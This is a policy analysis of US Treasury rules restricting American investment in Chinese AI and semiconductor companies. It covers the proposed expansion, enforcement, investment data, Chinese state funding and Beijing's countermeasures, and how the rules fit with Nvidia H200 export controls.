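Treasury would expand the blacklists that turn a notifiable deal into a prohibited one. It would add the Pentagon's 1260H list of Chinese military companies and, as WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) notes, a forthcoming list of biotechnology companies of concern. According to Rhodium Group, the ban would extend to affiliates and subsidiaries of the listed companies. The change would matter for ordinary chips, where an investor would have to check the target's whole corporate family against the lists before assuming that reporting the deal was enough, but not for AI, where every covered deal would be illegal anyway.

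Under Treasury's rule, Americans who make decisions at foreign companies also may not "knowingly direct" a deal that would be illegal for an American. In one of Treasury's examples, an American officer of a foreign company breaks the rule by voting to buy shares in a Chinese quantum-computer developer. An accountant who only checks the figures does not, because he has no authority over the decision. The officer can avoid the problem by recusing himself from the decision.

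Under the proposal, such executives would also have to notify Treasury personally of any notifiable deal they knowingly direct. This would give Treasury information about foreign investors that it cannot now require. Rhodium Group expects the requirement to complicate recusals, because executives would have to keep track of lawful deals as well as illegal ones. It also sees a risk that foreign companies will start to see American executives as a liability. A European firm that wants to buy into a Chinese chip-packaging company could keep Americans off its investment committee so that no one would have to notify Treasury of the deal.

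### A hundred notifications and one fine

The Treasury Department received roughly 100 notifications in 21 months, or about five a month. It says they all concerned chips or AI, but it has not said how many concerned each, how much money was involved or which companies received it. There may also be fewer deals than notifications, since several Americans who invest in the same funding round may each have to file. Judging compliance would require an independent count of the deals that should have been reported.

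Treasury says it has also been monitoring investments that may have been prohibited or that nobody reported. One such case has become public. Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* (2026) reports that Treasury fined Amidi, an American company, $200,000 in July 2026 for failing to report a $92,478 investment in Noematrix, and announced the fine on 7 October. AiSeek's *U.S. Treasury proposes expanding high-tech investment restrictions on China* (2026) adds that a subsidiary made the investment and describes Noematrix as a Chinese AI and robotics company.

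Amidi's fine was more than twice the size of the investment, for a deal that may have been legal if reported. At the end of 2024, the maximum civil penalty was $368,136 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and the fixed amount rises with inflation. Amidi therefore paid a little over half the maximum. Treasury evidently takes even small unreported deals seriously. But we can't tell from one case how many others Treasury has missed, or whether it would act as firmly against a large venture firm with good lawyers.

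For large deals, deterrence depends mostly on the chance of being caught. Suppose an investor expects an illegal $50 million deal to earn $10 million more than the best legal alternative. The maximum fine is $100 million, so if Treasury always imposed it, a 10% chance of detection would cancel the expected gain. At 2%, the expected fine would be $2 million. This calculation leaves out damage to the investor's reputation and possible criminal charges. Stan (2026) reports in *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* that Treasury can also force the sale of a prohibited investment and would keep that power under the proposal.

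Detecting violations requires staff. Congress authorised up to $150 million a year for the programme, but Skadden found that the funding request was under $10 million, with authority to hire seven civilians. Those employees would have to oversee more technologies and countries than the present rule covers. Ryan Majerus, a former American trade official now at the law firm King & Spalding, told Wiseman and Tang that he expected the eventual changes to be "more enforcement-minded". Stricter enforcement will be difficult with so few people.

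### Who should bear the uncertainty?

Businesses complain that Treasury makes them decide which companies are dangerous without defining its terms clearly enough. The US-China Business Council was among those asking for a tighter AI definition in 2024. Every loose term adds questions an investor must ask a Chinese company, which may be unwilling to answer or may fear that answering would break Chinese secrecy laws. Investors can't get certainty from Treasury either. It publishes no list of covered companies, and an investor who files a notification should expect only an acknowledgement that it arrived.

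The U.S. Treasury replies that an investor who makes the required inquiry before closing should be able to comply. It has also answered more than 50 frequently asked questions. In *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes the new proposal as "providing clarity" to investors.

The reply is a fair answer to the fear of honest mistakes, because a careful investor has a defence if a Chinese company deceives them. It doesn't help much with unclear definitions, such as what counts as developing AI. The December 2025 guidance is a better precedent, because Treasury answered investors' questions about specific features of stock offerings in terms they could apply to a contract.

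The confidential feedback process that Congress ordered could do the same for individual deals. Skadden expects it to be narrow and limited. Treasury could make it useful to other investors by publishing anonymised versions of its answers. That would cost far less than reviewing every deal, but the small office that has to find violations would also have to write the answers.

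## Has the rule slowed Chinese AI, and does it fit with chip export controls?

Better definitions and more enforcement staff would achieve little if the outbound rule did nothing to hold back Chinese AI. For the rule to have worked, it must have reduced American investment, the loss of American money and help must have hurt Chinese developers, and the damage must have been large enough to slow the country's AI as a whole. Lower investment alone would not prove harm, because a start-up may find money elsewhere. A country with dozens of competing developers can also lose a few without falling behind.

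### Did Americans invest less?

Researchers at CSET used the business database Crunchbase to count investments in Chinese AI companies from 2015 to 2021, before the rule existed. They found that 167 American investors took part in 401 deals, about 17% of all the deals they identified. Those rounds raised $40.2 billion, or 37% of what Chinese AI companies raised in that period. But that total includes money from all investors in those rounds, and the researchers could not tell how much of it was American. Of the deals with American investors, 91% were venture investments, the kind that most often come with advice and contacts.

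Figures for later years cover foreign investors in general. *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* (Leia Wang) and *Beijing takes the reins of dollar-starved unicorns* (Nikkei Asia) describe Chinese start-ups of all kinds. *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026) covers only AI, using data from the research firm PitchBook.

| Measure | Around 2018 | 2023 | 2025 |
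|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all venture deal value in deals with a foreign investor (Wang) | 54.8% | About 20% | No figure |
| Share of start-up funding raised abroad (Nikkei Asia) | About 50% | No figure | Just over 10% (January to August) |
| Share of AI venture deal value in deals with a foreign investor (Tng and George) | 9–10% at its peak, 2018–2021 | 3.7% | 7.1% |

CSET's figure for the American share alone is well above PitchBook's peak for all foreign investors, perhaps because the databases cover different deals or classify the Chinese arms of American firms differently. The trends within each database are therefore more useful than the levels.

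Most of the decline came before the rule took effect in January 2025. Some of it may still have been a response, because investors knew the rule was coming. According to Wang, after President Biden signed his order in August 2023, many international firms split off their Chinese businesses, shrank them or left China in anticipation of the rule. Sequoia Capital, one of the best-known American venture firms, had announced two months earlier that it would separate its Chinese arm.

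But anticipation can't explain the whole decline. China cracked down on its technology companies, fining Alibaba $2.8 billion in 2021 and forcing the ride-hailing company Didi to leave the New York Stock Exchange. Chinese companies also risked being delisted under a separate American law because of disputes about auditing. With New York listings in doubt, foreign venture investors had good reasons to leave regardless of what Treasury did.

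The foreign share of AI investment almost doubled between 2023 and 2025, which weakens the case that the rule had an effect. Applying the percentages to PitchBook's totals suggests that the value of deals with a foreign investor rose from about $290 million to $750 million. In the first months of 2026, such deals made up 21.6% of the total by value but only 2.9% by number, so a few very large rounds must account for the jump. Americans may have pulled back while investors from the Gulf or Singapore moved in, but the published figures don't separate American investors from other foreign ones. The threat of a ban probably drove away some American money in 2023 and 2024, but these data don't show how much.

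### Did Chinese companies suffer?

Tng and George report that early-stage investment in Chinese AI fell from $10.4 billion in 2021 to $3.3 billion in 2025, while investment in more established companies held up better. The rule could have caused this pattern by depriving founders of experienced backers, but so could a general retreat from risky investments. Total AI venture investment had already dropped from $23.3 billion in 2021 to $7.8 billion in 2023. It rose to $10.5 billion in 2025, the rule's first year, and investors put in another $9.1 billion by 12 April 2026.

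The Chinese state replaced much of the lost money. State-owned investors supplied 82% of new commitments to Chinese venture funds in 2024, according to Wang. In January 2025 the government set up a 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) fund for AI companies. That equals more than three-quarters of 2025 venture investment in Chinese AI, though the fund will spend it over several years. Within a year, the government also set up a 100 billion yuan national venture fund. PitchBook counted more than 140 AI deals with government-linked investors in 2025, compared with fewer than ten annually before 2018.

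State money often comes on worse terms. Wang explains that local officials, who change posts every three to five years, want results before they move and commonly require companies to reinvest in the local economy. Private Chinese funds are impatient too. More than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals require the company to buy back the investor's shares if it misses a target such as a listing date, and in about two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable. A founder who replaces an American backer with a Chinese one may therefore be worse off even if the amount of money is the same.

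Even so, Wang thinks the rule is unlikely to change the outcome, because lack of funding is not what limits Chinese AI. The article acknowledges that the rule still cuts off the intangible benefits of American investment, but does not estimate their value.

The histories of two leading developers support Wang's view on money. DeepSeek grew with funding from High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund run by its founder, so the rule had little or no American investment to remove. Accounts of its later fundraising conflict. PitchBook lists a $700 million deal in August 2025, but in a mid-2026 Chinese news report, *报道：月之暗面启动新一轮融资、剑指300亿美元估值，半年估值翻七倍*, Long Yue (龙玥) describes DeepSeek as still seeking its first outside round, at a valuation of about $50 billion. In May 2026, Chinese media reported that the "Big Fund", a state fund created to build up the chip industry, was leading the round.

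Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, has relied on outside investors from the start. Its backers include Alibaba, Tencent and HSG, formerly Sequoia's Chinese arm, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). Long Yue counts about $4.4 billion raised in five rounds between November 2025 and May 2026, the last of which was still closing at the time. In July Moonshot sought $1 billion to $2 billion more and raised $3.5 billion at a $35 billion valuation, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline gives the valuation in Singapore dollars.

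HSG's presence also complicates the argument about intangible benefits, because the people who had learned Sequoia's methods and built its Chinese network stayed when Sequoia left. A ban on new American investment can't remove the knowledge they already have.

But DeepSeek and Moonshot are poor examples for judging the damage the rule may have done, because both succeeded. If the rule does harm, it more likely harms start-ups that never found a good first investor, and few people outside China will have heard of them.

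### What a similar law did to American start-ups

The closest careful measurements come from restrictions on foreign investment in the United States. *Should Governments Restrict Foreign Investments in Startups?* (Paine, Townsend and Xu, 2025), a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) chapter, reviews studies of the 2018 law that let the U.S. government screen small foreign stakes in American start-ups. One study, by Paine, compares industries the law singled out with others. Chinese venture firms backed about 39% fewer start-ups in the affected industries, and the total number of start-ups raising venture money there fell by 10%.

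The second number is surprisingly large, because Chinese investors had taken part in only about a tenth of funding rounds in those industries. Losing 39% of their deals should have reduced the number of rounds by only about 4%, even if nobody replaced them. The chapter attributes the rest of the decline partly to broken partnerships. American venture firms that used to invest alongside Chinese ones also cut their U.S. investments by about 29% relative to their investments elsewhere. Start-ups that already had Chinese backers found it harder to raise their next round.

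If Chinese venture investors reacted in the same way to losing American partners, the outbound rule could do more damage than the small American share of deals suggests. There are several reasons to doubt that the result carries over in full:

- Washington did not offer American start-ups a large public fund to replace the Chinese money, whereas Beijing has spent heavily on its own start-ups.
- Chinese investors helped American biotechnology companies enter the Chinese market. An American investor offers a Chinese AI laboratory different things, such as reputation and access to American engineers.
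- Many American firms had already left China by 2025, so the rule itself had fewer partnerships to break.

According to the chapter, after a foreign corporation invests in an American start-up, companies in the investor's home country file more patents in the same technology, especially if that country was behind. By the same logic, an American company with a stake in a Chinese start-up could learn from it in fields where China leads. The research covers only corporate investors and American start-ups, so it doesn't show how much Americans have learned in China. But it gives a reason to think that a ban on investment in all Chinese AI, including robotics, would deprive Americans of knowledge as well as profits.

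### How good Chinese models are now

Chinese developers have come close to the American frontier while the rule has been in force. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, approached the performance of the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models. On 3 December its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, led all open-weight models (those anyone can download and run) on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, released in April, with Huawei chips and said the model performed near the frontier, according to The Next Web's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms*.

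The rule has not stopped Chinese companies from building excellent models. It may still have slowed them, but no one can observe how good their models would be without it. The rule is also less than two years old. Moonshot raised $1 billion in February 2024, almost a year before the rule took effect. If the rule mainly hurts companies looking for their first investors, the effect would show up among laboratories founded in 2025 or later, most of which have not had time to train a leading model.

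Moonshot raised far more money than it had asked for in July, while demand for Kimi K3 strained its computing capacity. A White House official accused it of training the model on restricted Nvidia chips. A company in that position needs hardware more than it needs another investor. This is one company in an unusually good year for fundraising, but its situation fits Wang's view that money is not the main constraint on Chinese developers.

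### Beijing's limits on American money

The effect of the American rule has been even harder to isolate since April 2026, when Bloomberg reported that Chinese regulators had told Moonshot and StepFun, another model developer, to reject American investment unless the government approved it. Profit's *China to curb US investment in tech companies, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) adds that the regulators decided on similar limits for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, including on sales of existing shares to Americans. The Next Web noted at the time that no Chinese official had publicly confirmed the policy.

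If the reports are right, an American fund that stayed out of Moonshot's July round may have been complying with the American rule or with Beijing's limits. Even if Congress repealed the American rule, the fund would still need Beijing's permission under those limits. Only the first 15 months or so, from January 2025 to April 2026, offer a fairly clean test of the American rule's own effect. Beijing may also have acted partly in retaliation, which would make some of the investment lost to its limits an indirect effect of American policy.

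China has also made it harder for investors to cash out. After blocking Meta's purchase of Manus, it adopted rules that let officials review foreign takeovers of companies whose technology came from China, even if the companies have moved abroad, according to The Next Web's *China formalises tougher outbound-investment rules after the Meta-Manus blockade*. That article says the rules took effect immediately in June, while *Beijing clarifies outbound investment rules after Manus deal block* (Cheng, 2026) gives the date as 1 July. A venture investor who can no longer count on selling a Chinese start-up to an American buyer has less reason to invest.

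China's commerce ministry nevertheless asked Washington in October to stop expanding its rule, as The News International's *China urges US to halt expansion of outbound investment curbs* (2026) reported. The two positions are compatible if Chinese officials want to choose which American investments to accept. That would suggest they see some value in American money but also a risk that it gives Americans influence over sensitive technology.

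### Will allied investors fill the gap?

Other foreign investors can replace Americans only if their own governments let them. Many allied countries have offices that could police such investments, and Paine and colleagues count 37 countries that have adopted investment screening since 1995. But those offices mostly examine incoming investment, and a law that screens only incoming investment does not stop a German or Japanese fund from investing in a Beijing laboratory.

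The European Union has moved more cautiously than the United States on outbound investment. In January 2025 the European Commission recommended that member governments review their companies' investments abroad in chips, AI and quantum technology and report back by mid-2026, but it did not ban any investments. Rhodium Group expects the Trump administration to use clauses in recent trade deals to press trading partners to align their investment screening and export controls with American rules. This suggests that the partners' rules do not yet match the American ban.

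Foreign participation in Chinese AI deals has risen since 2023, as we would expect if other foreign investors were replacing Americans, though the figures don't show where the money came from. Replacement would weaken the rule less if the officials who wrote it are right that American investors bring intangible benefits. Rhodium Group says Treasury itself worries that, in biotechnology, European drug companies will remain free to draw on Chinese research while American ones can't.

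### Money, advice and chips

Chip export controls probably do more than the outbound rule to constrain a Chinese developer like Moonshot, because advanced chips are harder to replace than U.S. investment. Developers can raise money from many other sources, including the Chinese state, but very few companies make the most advanced AI chips, and Chinese replacements are still hard to produce in quantity.

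Critics can therefore accuse the administration of having its priorities backwards. In January 2026 it eased export controls so that Nvidia could seek licences to sell China the H200, a powerful chip used to train and run AI models, but in October it proposed to ban investment in every Chinese AI developer. Rhodium Group contrasts the breadth of that proposal with the "laissez-faire approach" the administration has mostly taken to technology controls. Washington approved H200 sales to ten companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, which both own part of Moonshot. The proposal would stop an American from privately buying a small stake in Moonshot, while Nvidia could still seek to sell thousands of processors to Alibaba and Tencent.

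The January policy capped H200 exports to China at half of sales to American customers. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, puts that cap at about 890,000 chips. It estimates that selling that many would raise China's total AI computing power by more than 250% over its projected level for 2026. With 280,000 of the chips, it estimates, DeepSeek would match the computing power of Colossus 2, a giant data centre that Elon Musk's xAI was running by March. IAPS also argues that nobody can reliably keep the chips away from the Chinese military once they are in the country.

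Actual deliveries have been much smaller. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of the licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but has since stopped shipping them and has no plans to resume, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The company gave no reason. Beijing has restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. In November, about 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale deliveries, though several big Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

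If all ten approved companies had received that many, the total would be 100,000 chips, or about a ninth of the cap. Scaling IAPS's estimate down to that total gives an increase in computing power of about 28%. Releasing the chips in Hong Kong would add roughly another 170%. These figures are rough, but they show that the effect of the American policy now depends largely on a decision by the Chinese government.

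Defenders of the administration can reply that the investment rule and chip export controls restrict different things. Craig Singleton argues that capital can speed up military work just as technology transfers can, which implies that a government should restrict investment whatever it decides about chips. Defenders can also argue that selling H200s keeps Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia and takes customers from Huawei, whereas American investment helps strengthen a Chinese company permanently. Beijing's import limits suggest that Chinese officials worry about that dependence.

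This reply shows that the outbound rule isn't redundant, but it does less to justify the combination, because a developer can also use an H200 to train a model that it keeps for good. The better case for using the two tools together concerns Chinese chipmakers. When export controls keep out American processors, Chinese developers have to buy from domestic suppliers such as Moore Threads, which makes those suppliers more attractive to investors. The outbound rule then stops American venture funds from financing them. Venture investment in Chinese AI chip companies still doubled to $1.6 billion in 2025, so at best the rule has slowed a growing industry.

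The administration has also tightened export controls recently. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. The rule also adds licence requirements for sending such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

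The new rule closes an obvious gap in the older controls, under which a Chinese laboratory with plenty of money but too few chips could rent them in Malaysia. It also brings chip policy closer to Treasury's stricter approach to investment, but the January policy on H200 sales remains the main exception.
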